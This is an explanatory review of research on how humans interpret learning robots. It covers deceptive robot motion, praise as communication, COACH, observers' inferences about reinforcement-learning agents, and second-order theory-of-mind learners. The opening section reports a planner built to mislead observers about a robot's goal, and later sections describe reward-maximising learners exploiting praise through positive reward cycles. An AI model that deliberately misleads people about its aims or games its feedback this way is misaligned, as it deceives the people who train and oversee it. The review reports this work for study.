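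*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) applied the idea to a robot that reaches for one of two bottles. The paper kept the formula for the observer's inference but reversed the objective, so that the planner minimises the probability the observer assigns to the true goal along the path. With two possible goals, this makes the false one look as likely as possible. The robot exaggerates its movement towards the wrong bottle and turns late towards the true goal.

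People use much the same strategy. When the researchers asked six novices to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot, 67% of the paths exaggerated the movement towards another goal. Another 14% alternated between suggesting the two goals, and about 5% kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible. In a later study, the planner's path deceived observers almost as well as one designed by a professional animator.

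Deceptive motion has harmless uses, for instance in games, where an opponent that never feints is dull. It can also improve people's impressions of a robot, but it can damage their trust, especially if they think the robot meant to deceive them. Some people didn't believe that a robot could deceive on purpose and explained what they had seen in another way. The strategy that worked best in a single encounter was no longer effective when the robot had to deceive the same people repeatedly.

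A robot can use the calculation more cooperatively, to check whether an efficient path would accidentally mislead someone. The ordinary agent in the 2022 study had no such check. It took its usual route to a fruit that the students couldn't see, and all 12 thought it was going for the other fruit.

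## How human teachers misread a learning agent

Someone who misreads a robot's route may step the wrong way. If that person is also training the robot with praise and criticism, the mistake can change how the robot behaves from then on. Teachers judge an action partly by what they think the learner is trying to do, how skilled it is and how it will interpret the feedback, and they can be wrong about any of these.

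### Praise as a message

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of using praise and punishment. A teacher who uses them as *reinforcement* sets up incentives so that a learner that collects as much reward as possible ends up doing the right thing. A teacher who uses them as *communication* tells the learner which actions are right and expects it to work out the rest. The two methods are the same for a single choice, such as which lever to press, but can differ when a task has several steps.

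Their example is a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. Suppose the path takes four steps. The owner gives praise worth 0.5 for each of the first three and 1 for the last, which takes Fido indoors and ends the lesson. Steps back earn nothing (these numbers are invented). A learner that treats praise as information will understand that it should go to the house. A reinforcement learner adds up the numbers instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has these options on the last tile before the house:

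- It can go in and earn 1.
- It can step back and forward again forever, and earn $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^3 \times 0.5 + \dots = 0.45/(1-0.81) \approx 2.37$.

So Fido never goes in. Going back and forth is a *positive reward cycle*, a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. A time limit doesn't solve the problem. In ten steps, ignoring the discount, Fido could earn 2.5 by walking straight in, or 4 by going back and forth three times first. The owner could break the cycle by praising only the arrival, or by punishing each step back by more than 0.26.

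In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 39 people gave feedback to 24 virtual dogs, each of which took a single step on a grid of nine tiles. The feedback ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats. For 36 of the people, it contained at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps that gives the dog a net reward. For loops that mixed reward and punishment, Ho and colleagues used each person's own judgment of whether a dog would accept the mixture. Even a six-step loop through the garden earned 1.20 on average, where the largest reward for one step was 1. Sixteen people tended to reward any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house.

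Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers stop praising the early steps once a dog has learned them. They programmed a dog to improve over several simulated days, whatever feedback it got. People's praise fell but was still clearly positive after the dog had behaved perfectly for seven days. By then the net reward for the garden loop was no longer significantly above zero, although shorter loops may still have given a net reward. The teachers judged the dog's ability very accurately, with an average correlation of 0.95 between their ratings and its true ability, but they were wrong about why it improved. In the first version of this experiment, all 37 teachers rated themselves above the midpoint as trainers, even though their feedback had no effect on the dog.

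In the last three studies, with 180 people each, the learners did respond to feedback. Some maximised the sum of rewards. Others treated feedback as evidence about the teacher's target policy $\pi^*$, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, and $f_i$ is the feedback for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Repeated praise for a step makes this learner more certain that the step is right, but the learner gains nothing by collecting more praise.

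People taught the whole task to the learners that used Bayes' rule. The reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path but often didn't go into the house, and the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the less success people tended to have in training it. Simulated teachers with suitable incentives could train every type of learner, but people didn't reduce their praise when a learner exploited it. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

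This is strong evidence that people use praise to communicate by default, but the lessons were short, and nobody was told that they were teaching a robot. Someone who watched a robot walk back and forth outside a door for a week might well start teaching it differently. The virtual learners also received no penalty for moving, and a penalty for each step would keep some cycles from earning a net reward.

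### The same step can earn praise or blame

The Bayesian learner assumes that praise means the action was right. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that praise can also mean the action was better than usual. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones, and told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green tiles.

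A quantity called the *advantage* captures this kind of comparison:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the discounted reward it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. Suppose that crossing the green tiles is worth 2 to the teacher, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that always crosses the green tiles, zero for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the best route.

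The table compares these predictions with people's feedback on the first step of the third round, on a scale from −50 to 50:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback for the same step | Prediction from the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

The change from positive to negative shows that people took the dog's earlier behaviour into account. But earlier behaviour alone doesn't explain the middle row, where people punished the "alright" dog for carrying on as before. They seem to have judged the dog partly by its past behaviour and partly by what the task required.

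Other research supports both standards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studied people who compared two stretches of behaviour. Their preferences depended less on total reward than on *regret*, or how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible decisions. Regret alone can't explain the dog results, since it would be the same for all three dogs. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people how they would help a learning robot. Some compared the robot's behaviour with its past or expected behaviour, and others compared it with the demands of the task.

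Scoring each step by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best step, would also prevent positive reward cycles, because no score would be above zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that an agent treating exact scores of this kind as rewards still has the same best policies. Ho and colleagues' participants instead praised every good step.

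### The COACH algorithm

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm for teachers who judge a learner against its current behaviour. They called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action $a$ in state $s$, it uses the teacher's feedback $f$ to update the policy's parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a network:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

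The gradient $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the parameters in that direction, and negative feedback moves them in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by the action's probability stops common actions from gaining more just because the learner tries them more often.

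Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of turning left, and the robot turns left when its probability of doing so is 0.2. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, feedback of +1 raises the log-odds by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which brings the probability to 0.27. Feedback of −1 would instead lower the probability from 0.2 to 0.14.

COACH doesn't add up praise over future steps, because it assumes that the teacher has already considered the consequences. When Fido steps back, he gets no feedback and his policy stays the same. Praise makes each step forward more likely, so he eventually goes in.

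The method climbs to a local optimum if the feedback satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = Q^\pi(s,a) - v(s)$$

where $v$ can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. This requires a lot of the teacher, who must judge the long-term value of an action given what this particular learner will do next. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that teachers can't look inside the learner and have to estimate its policy from its actions.

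The freedom to choose $v$ helps COACH tolerate misjudgements. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that a fairly good dog always crosses the green tiles. The teacher will give +8 for the best route, +4 for the detour and 0 for crossing the green tiles. All three scores are too high by the same amount, so the best route still gains most on average. But this works only if the teacher can express the differences between the routes. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024), a later version designed for noisy feedback, defines feedback as either 1 or −1. The teacher would then give the best route and the detour the same score, which would not teach the dog to prefer the best route.

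A teacher's mistaken belief about what the learner will do next can cause harm even at the level of single actions, because it may affect some actions more than others. If a teacher thinks that a robot turning left will go on to the stairs, they will lower their rating of the left turn but not of the right turn.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera data that the trainer couldn't see. To allow for human reaction time, the program applied feedback to the action six decisions earlier. It also gave some credit to the actions before that one, which could bring back a weak form of the cycle, since praise for a step forward would also reward a step back just before it. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

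TAMER, an earlier algorithm that predicts the teacher's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, learned only three of the five behaviors. In one test, the trainer gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive towards a cylinder. When both objects were present, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered its prediction for staying still. In COACH, any reward makes the action more likely. However, the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, so the test doesn't show that a novice could do as well.

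### What has followed COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH wrongly leaves out the discount factor. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of 0.5, right is better, at 10 against 9. COACH behaves as if the factor were 1 and goes left.

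Their version, E-COACH, adds the discount. They proved that it converges if the teacher is consistent, whether the feedback is the immediate reward, a judgement of whether each action was right, or the advantage. It also did well with all three kinds of feedback in simulations on a 10 by 10 grid. However, the proof for right-or-wrong feedback uses a sum of approvals over infinitely many steps. In a task that ends at the goal, as Fido's does, an algorithm that maximises this sum could fall into a positive reward cycle again, because reaching the goal ends the approvals.

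*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the recognition that human feedback is not the reward of a Markov decision process as the central theoretical contribution of this research. But the extensions of this research deal with larger networks, discounting and noise, and don't estimate what the teacher believes about the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues had suggested studying how people model an agent's policy and how that model differs from the actual policy.

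### What observers infer about a learning robot

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine being a robot's teacher but gave them no way to intervene. In live teaching, feedback changes the robot's behaviour, which makes it hard to tell what the teacher understood beforehand.

The researchers began by interviewing nine people, five of whom had studied some reinforcement learning. The participants watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening in its "brain". The agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each square. The interviews produced 264 statements, from which the researchers drew four themes: the agent's goals (23 mentions), its knowledge (36), its decision making (50) and its learning mechanisms (18).

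For the second study, they recruited 34 people online and replaced the humanlike character with robots. A cleaning robot, again using tabular Q-learning, had to clean up two patches of dirt and reach the exit without hitting vases. A robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. It used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous movements that relies on neural networks. Each person watched three clips per task, from early, middle and late in training, and answered an open question on each theme after every clip. This gave 816 responses, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements and sorted into four groups per theme:

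| Theme | What people inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task; doing it better; exploring the surroundings; no goal | "find the dirt and clean it" |
| Knowledge | What the task is; how to do it; what is around; no knowledge | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decision making | Undirected; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; none | "mostly moves at random" |
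| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback; reasoning; no learning | "the robot learns by practicing" |

People's inferences changed as training progressed. Early on, some said the robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but almost no one said this by the last clips. People rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and the ratings tended to rise. Their estimates of progress also followed the robots' real learning curves. They correctly thought the cleaning robot was learning faster at first and the arm was learning faster later.

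Like Ho and colleagues' teachers, these observers could tell how well a learner was doing but often misunderstood how it learned. One observer thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, although it had only a table of values. Observers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases. The videos may have added to the confusion because they showed policies saved at intervals, which for the cleaning robot were 500 attempts apart. If the robot hit a vase in one scene and avoided it in the next, it might seem to have learned from that one mistake, when it had actually made hundreds of attempts that the video didn't show.

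Observers also attributed aims to the agents that their rewards didn't include. In the interviews, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Its reward didn't include safety, but it had reason to avoid holes because falling into one ended the attempt. A teacher who took this for a general concern for safety would expect the agent to be careful even where accidents didn't reduce its reward. In the second study, people inferred that the arm wanted to place the medication safely for the patient, although its reward depended only on the distances between arm, box and target, plus a large bonus for delivery. These people had read a description of the rewards, but the story about a patient may have suggested the aim.

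The second study is weaker evidence for the four themes than its size suggests, because the questionnaire asked about each theme by name. The variety of answers within each theme is more informative. One researcher did most of the coding, though others reviewed it. Of the 34 participants, 26 were men. Nobody taught the robots, so the study can't show whether wrong inferences lead to worse feedback. Hilpert and colleagues name live teaching as the next step.

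The 2026 paper on how people would help a robot drew on the same 34 people, and its 204 answers are also hypothetical. They suggest that a feedback button would miss much of what teachers want to convey. Some people chose to coach the robot, but others wanted to tell it where the vases were, give it better sensors or remove some of the vases. Some would deliberately do nothing, either to let the robot explore or because it seemed to have mastered the task, and COACH learns nothing when people give no feedback.

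### What the agent would have to model

To interpret feedback correctly, an agent needs an estimate of what the teacher believes about it. One way to include this is to extend the Bayesian learner's formula with a variable $m$, the teacher's picture of the learner:

$$P(\pi^* \mid h_t) \propto P(\pi^*) \sum_m P(m \mid \text{what the teacher has seen}) \prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*, m)$$

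The teacher's picture of the learner, $m$, would include the goals the teacher attributes to the learner, what the teacher thinks it knows and can do, and how the teacher expects it to use feedback. Estimating $m$ is a second-order inference, because the learner must infer what the teacher believes about it. For simplicity, this version keeps $m$ fixed during the lesson.

Suppose a dog gets praise for taking the detour, and considers it equally likely that the teacher wants the detour or the best route. If the teacher wants the detour, praise has a probability of 0.9. If the teacher wants the best route, the probability depends on the teacher's picture of the dog. A teacher who thinks that it usually crosses the green tiles might praise the detour as an improvement with probability 0.8, while one who thinks that it already knows the best route would do so with probability 0.1. These invented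 numbers give different conclusions from the same praise:

| What the teacher thinks the dog usually does | Probability that the teacher wants the detour |
|---|---|
| Crosses the green tiles | $0.9/(0.9+0.8) \approx 0.53$ |
| Takes the best route | $0.9/(0.9+0.1) = 0.90$ |

Teachers can also be wrong about what they have just seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes assigning feedback to the behaviour the person believes took place instead of the actual behaviour. If a robot hand is only in front of a ball but seems to be holding it, praise should count in favour of holding the ball. The paper is theoretical. Because an exact model of a person's beliefs may be unattainable, it studies looser models that can still represent every set of rewards and feedback compatible with the true model.

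The agent could ease the problem by showing the teacher what it has learned. *Grounding Insight* (2026) proposes doing this with an artificial emotional signal, since teachers are often unsure whether an agent is learning at all. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019) found that feedback from the learner made teachers' understanding of it more accurate in several of the conditions where they had badly misjudged it. When the learner could not learn one of the rules, teachers who saw its feedback gave more examples and kept trying until they realised that the rule could not be taught.

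## A learner that detects and corrects its teacher's mistaken beliefs about it

Feedback from a learner can also mislead its teacher. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) considers a robot that is learning to sort cards and always makes the remark it expects to gain the most information from. If the robot makes the same remark twice in a row, the teacher may conclude that it has stopped learning. If it brings up pile 3 while the teacher is working on pile 1, it seems lost. The teacher may then underestimate what the robot knows and repeat lessons the robot has already mastered. The teacher may also overestimate what the robot knows, because a flat statement such as "Reds belong in Pile 1" can make a guess sound certain.

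In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that models what its teacher thinks it knows and chooses its feedback accordingly. They tested it with people. Like PublicSelf, the learner makes a second-order inference, but it also revises that inference based on what the teacher does next.

### A rule that can seem taught too early

The person teaches a sorting rule by placing cards in two bins. Each card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, and each feature has three possible values. A rule uses one feature. It assigns one value to bin 1 and another to bin 2, and cards with the third value can go in either. There are 24 possible rules. In the rule Callaghan and colleagues used for their simulations, diamonds go in bin 1, ovals go in bin 2, and squiggles can go in either.

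After each card, the learner makes a statement about the rule. The lesson continues until the teacher declares that the learner knows the rule for certain, and it resumes if the teacher is wrong.

The third value makes this harder than it looks. Suppose the teacher puts only diamonds in bin 1 and only ovals in bin 2. To someone who knows the rule, the lesson seems clear. But three shape rules fit all of these cards, no matter how many the teacher plays:

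| Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Either bin | Card that would rule this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Ovals | Squiggles | None, because this is the true rule |
| Diamonds | Squiggles | Ovals | A squiggle in bin 1 |
| Squiggles | Ovals | Diamonds | A squiggle in bin 2 |

The teacher also has to rule out colour, fill and number. For example, putting cards of all three colours in bin 1 would rule out colour, because every colour rule bars one colour from that bin. A learner that works by strict elimination could identify the rule from four well-chosen cards, but at least two of them would have to be squiggles, which seem to have nothing to do with the rule.

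### A planning model that includes the other party

The learner represents the teacher using an *interactive POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a planning model for an agent that can't fully observe the state it is in. The agent gives each possible state a probability and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. The interactive version, which dates from 2005, adds models of other agents to the state.

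*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011, a reissue of the original paper) describes a game in which an agent stands in front of two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives a penalty of 100. For a penalty of 1, the agent can listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right door has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.97 and the expected value to about 6.7, so the agent should open the right door.

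With two players, the game places the tiger at random again whenever either one opens a door. If the other player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is out of date, the probability is only 0.85, and the agent should keep listening. The agent therefore has to estimate whether the other player opened a door, which depends on what that player had heard and believed.

An ordinary POMDP treats the other player as random noise. In the interactive version, a level-0 agent still does this, a level-1 agent models a level-0 player, a level-2 agent models a level-1 player, and so on. For the card task, the nesting works like this:

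- The learner gives each of the 24 rules a probability.
- The teacher has a picture of what the learner believes about the rules.
- The second-order learner estimates that picture.

A zeroth-order learner models only the probability of each rule. A first-order learner would also model what the teacher believes the rule to be. Callaghan and colleagues did not test a first-order learner because the teacher knows the rule, so modeling the teacher's belief about it adds nothing.

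In shortened form, the learner updates its beliefs as follows:

$$b(is^t) \propto \Omega(o^t \mid is^t) \sum_{is^{t-1}} b(is^{t-1})\, T(s^t, s^{t-1})\, P(b_H^t \mid b_H^{t-1}, a_H^{t-1})$$

An interactive state $is$ combines a possible rule $s$ with a possible teacher. The first factor, $\Omega$, is the probability of the observed card placement $o^t$ given that rule and teacher. $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to the next. The last factor describes how $b_H$, the teacher's beliefs about the learner, changes after the teacher's action $a_H$.

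### Two biases in the teacher's reasoning

Callaghan and colleagues give the learner several models of the teacher, some of which include biases. One bias is the *representativeness heuristic*, the habit of judging how probable something is by how similar it is to what one has in mind. A teacher who relies on it will think diamonds and ovals convey the rule best, because they resemble it, and will neglect squiggles. Another is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes or expects. A teacher with this bias will expect statements about diamonds and ovals and consider a remark about colour irrelevant.

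The model represents both biases in the same way. An observation function gives the probability of an observation in each state, and the model weights this probability by how similar the observation's features are to the rule's. A parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. The representativeness heuristic distorts the teacher's idea of what the learner infers from a card, while confirmation bias distorts what the teacher infers from the learner's statements.

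The learner detects a bias by comparing the teacher's cards with what a biased teacher and an unbiased teacher would each be likely to play. Suppose a biased teacher would play another diamond with probability 0.6 and an unbiased one with probability 0.3 (these numbers are invented). If the learner starts from even odds, its estimate of the probability that the teacher is biased rises to 0.67 after one diamond and 0.89 after three, so it needs a few cards before it can adapt.

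This account of teacher error is narrow, since real teachers may also be tired, careless or confused about the rule. The learner can only choose among the explanations its designers gave it.

### Deciding when to mention the teacher's aim

By default, the learner makes a *confidence statement* about a feature that would be very useful to clarify. The statement starts with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how sure the learner is. When it detects that the teacher is mistaken about what the learner knows, it adds an *understanding statement*, which begins "It seems like you want me to know". For example, the learner might say that the teacher seems to want to convey shape, then add that the rule could still be about fill.

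To decide whether a feature value $\phi$ deserves an understanding statement, the learner calculates a score:

$$R(\phi) = b(\phi) \sum_m b(m) \sum_{b_0 \in m} b_0(\phi)\, \lvert b(\phi) - b_0(\phi) \rvert$$

Here $b(\phi)$ is the probability the learner assigns to $\phi$, $b(m)$ is the probability it assigns to teacher model $m$, and $b_0(\phi)$ is the probability a teacher who fits $m$ thinks the learner assigns to $\phi$. The difference between $b(\phi)$ and $b_0(\phi)$ is the teacher's error. The learner makes the statement if the score exceeds a threshold the researchers chose by experiment.

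Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the learner gives shape a probability of 0.6. A biased teacher would think the learner's probability was 0.95, while an unbiased one would correctly estimate 0.6. If the learner is 90% sure the teacher is biased, the score is $0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.35 \approx 0.18$. If it is only 30% sure, the score is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner would make the statement only in the first case.

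The formula can give a low score even when the teacher is almost completely wrong. If the learner is certain about shape and the teacher thinks the learner gives it a probability of only 0.05, the score is at most $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$. The score therefore works well for teachers who overestimate the learner's progress but poorly for those who badly underestimate it. Teachers who underestimate it may keep repeating what the learner has mastered, which was one of the problems that Callaghan and colleagues set out to solve in 2025. An "I know" statement could still help such a teacher.

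### One simulated lesson

Before testing people, Callaghan and colleagues ran lessons with simulated teachers. After the first card from a biased teacher, both the second-order and the zeroth-order learner said they were unsure whether the rule was about colour. Their later statements differed:

| Card | What the second-order learner says the teacher wants it to know | What it says is still possible | Zeroth-order learner's statement |
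|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The rule is about shape | Colour | "I think the Class is Shape" |
| 7 | The rule is about shape | Fill | "I think the Class is Shape" |
| 23 | Diamonds belong in bin 1 | Squiggles | "I think Bin 1 is Diamond" |
| 31 | Ovals belong in bin 2 | Squiggles | "I think Bin 2 is Oval" |

At card 5, the zeroth-order learner's statement gives the teacher no hint about what to play next. The second-order learner's statement identifies colour as the alternative to shape, so a teacher who understands it can play cards that distinguish the two. Two cards later, the alternative is fill. By card 23, the learner is unsure whether bin 1 is for diamonds or squiggles, which a squiggle in bin 2 would resolve. At card 31, it has the same uncertainty about bin 2, which a squiggle in bin 1 would resolve. A teacher who thinks only of diamonds and ovals never plays either of these cards.

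By the end, the second-order learner gave the correct teacher model a probability of 0.99. This shows that the learner can detect a bias. But both lessons were still going at card 31, so they don't show that its feedback shortens a lesson.

With an unbiased teacher, both learners said "I know Bin 2 is Oval" at card 7. But at card 5, the second-order learner had told the teacher that they seemed to want squiggles in bin 1, although the rule put diamonds there. It had attributed a mistaken belief to a teacher who had neither bias, and had also misjudged what the teacher was trying to convey. The error did no visible harm in this lesson, but a person who hears several such remarks might stop listening.

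### The study with human teachers

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people to teach virtual learners. They excluded three who had not understood the task and two whose software had malfunctioned, and analysed the results of the other 30. Each person taught three learners, in an order that varied between people, and could earn up to an extra dollar by ending the session as soon as the learner knew the rule.

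The second-order learner sometimes gives two statements, and the extra information alone could help the teacher. The researchers therefore let the other two learners sometimes give two confidence statements as well. ToM-0 did so whenever the second-order learner would have, and ToM-0 Random did so at random.

The main measure was how informative each card was, as a share of what the best available card would have taught the learner. The table compares the second-order learner with the other two:

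| Measure | Against ToM-0 | Against ToM-0 Random |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cards after one statement | No significant difference reported | Higher |
| Informativeness of cards after two statements | Higher | Higher |
| Rated usefulness of feedback | Higher (3.62 against 3.14) | Higher (3.62 against 3.14) |
| Surplus cards after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference | No significant difference |
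| Time per card and per session | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Teachers' confidence | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The second-order learner did not beat ToM-0 after one-statement feedback, on session time, on surplus cards or on teacher confidence. People's average confidence that it was learning from them was 2.45, compared with 2.47 for ToM-0. According to the paper's discussion, the second-order learner had an advantage over both baselines after one-statement feedback, but in the reported tests it had one only over ToM-0 Random.

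Teachers needed slightly fewer cards to end a session successfully with the second-order learner than with ToM-0. This is weak evidence, because the overall comparison of the three learners was not significant ($p < 0.082$). Many participants wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or hard to tell apart. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the task being simple, and conclude that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily noticing.

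The result for two-statement feedback is the most convincing. The advantage over ToM-0 was clear ($p < 0.0025$), and the two learners had the same rule for when to give a second statement, so the content of the statements must have made the difference. For the comparison with ToM-0 Random, the researchers left out that learner's first steps because it could give two statements at the very start, when many cards are highly informative, which would have made it look better than it was.

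ToM-0 used the second-order model's timing, so it was not really an ordinary zeroth-order learner. This makes it a demanding baseline, and the lack of a difference after one-statement feedback is less surprising. The timing alone may have helped, since teachers played more informative cards after one-statement feedback from ToM-0 than from ToM-0 Random. But that difference ($p \approx 0.025$) would not be significant after a standard correction for three comparisons.

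The study lacks a useful control. The second-order learner named a feature together with its rival, as in "shape, but possibly fill", which lets a teacher work out which card to play next. A zeroth-order learner could have named the two most likely features without any model of the teacher. If it had done equally well, the benefit would have come from naming both features and not from theory of mind.

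The researchers also measured which cards people chose, but not whether their beliefs about the learner became more accurate. The closest measure was how often teachers tried to end the session too early. They did this less often with the second-order learner than with ToM-0, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p < 0.065$). The study therefore gives good evidence that the feedback improved the next card, but only weak evidence that it corrected teachers' beliefs. The researchers could have tested this directly by asking teachers during the lesson which rules they thought the learner still considered possible.

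### Reading a person's beliefs from their movements

Most earlier second-order models assumed what a person believed at first, then simulated how the robot's behaviour would change that belief. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) call this an open-loop model because it ignores the person's response. Brooks and Szafir tried to infer the belief from that response instead. For instance, someone walking past a robot arm may pass close to it if they expect it to stay over its box, and give it more room if they think it might swing out.

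Researchers recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to a goal. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased the person. The researchers told people which of these to expect, gave them a practice round and made them predict a move correctly before continuing, so they knew what each person believed. A program then used Bayes' rule to find the belief that best explained each person's moves.

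The program identified the right belief 45.2% of the time and ranked it in its top two 78.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 25% and 50%. The program mostly confused beliefs that call for similar caution. It mixed up a stationary robot with one heading for a fixed place, both of which people can safely pass at close range, and a random robot with a chasing one. A person's path seems to show whether they think a robot is safe more clearly than what they think it will do.

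That is enough for some purposes. A robot that sees someone walk far around it could slow down or signal its next move without knowing exactly what the person fears. Brooks and Szafir had expected the extra inference to improve the program's estimates of where people were going, but the estimates were not significantly better than those of a simpler program that assumed people treated the robot as a fixed obstacle.

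This study was also designed so that people held correct beliefs about the robot, and the program assumed that those beliefs didn't change as people moved. The card-sorting learner's task is harder because its teacher's beliefs can be wrong and can change after every statement. It combines the two approaches by predicting how each card and statement will affect the teacher's beliefs, then checking its models of the teacher against the next card.

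### Correcting beliefs about the world

A person can also hold a false belief about the surroundings rather than the robot. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, studied this in an online experiment with 110 people. Each person saw where a ball and a teddy bear were in a simulated room. Fog then covered the room, and the program swapped the toys. The person told a robot whether to collect the left or the right toy first. There were four versions of the robot, and each person saw one:

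| What the robot takes into account | What it does |
|---|---|
| The person's beliefs and wishes | Reports the swap and asks which toy to collect |
| Beliefs only | Reports the swap and collects the toy it has found |
| Wishes only | Collects the toy it has found and says it is the one the person suggested |
| Neither | Goes to the place the person did not choose and collects the toy there |

People found the two robots that reported the swap more transparent than the two that did not. The transparency score combined how well people understood the robot, how well they could predict it, and how much it behaved as they expected. The scores of the two robots that reported the swap did not differ significantly.

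Angelopoulos and colleagues predicted that the most transparent robot would be trusted most, but the results did not confirm this. The only significant difference in trust was between the robot that considered beliefs alone and the one that considered neither beliefs nor wishes.

The experiment supports telling people when something has changed. It is weaker evidence for modelling their beliefs, because a robot with no such model could have announced the swap whenever it found that the toys had moved. A model becomes more useful after the announcement, when the robot must judge whether the person accepted it. In one of the researchers' demonstrations, the user ignored the explanation and told the robot to pick up the toy in front of it. The user's belief was still marked as false in the robot's model until the user could see the robot holding the bear.

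This is still first-order inference, since the belief is about toys. A person can check a belief about toys by looking at them, but can't see what a learner knows.

A robot that can detect false beliefs also has to decide which ones to correct. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot stays silent about a false belief until the belief hinders the person. When a man can't find an apple because he is mistaken about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This avoids needless interruptions but would suit teaching less well, because a teacher who wrongly thinks the learner has finished will stop teaching without ever getting stuck. The card-sorting learner's threshold lets it speak up earlier, at the risk of false alarms like the one in the simulated lesson. *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines how such corrections affect people's trust in a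 robot and their view of its social competence.

### How deep the nesting should go

In principle, the learner could also model what the teacher thinks the learner believes about the teacher, and so on without end, but each level requires much more computation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers $M$ models at every level, solving an interactive POMDP of level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3, and each of them is already hard to solve.

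*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes three sources of this difficulty. The agent must consider every combination of world state and other agents' beliefs, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks, and nesting makes both problems worse.

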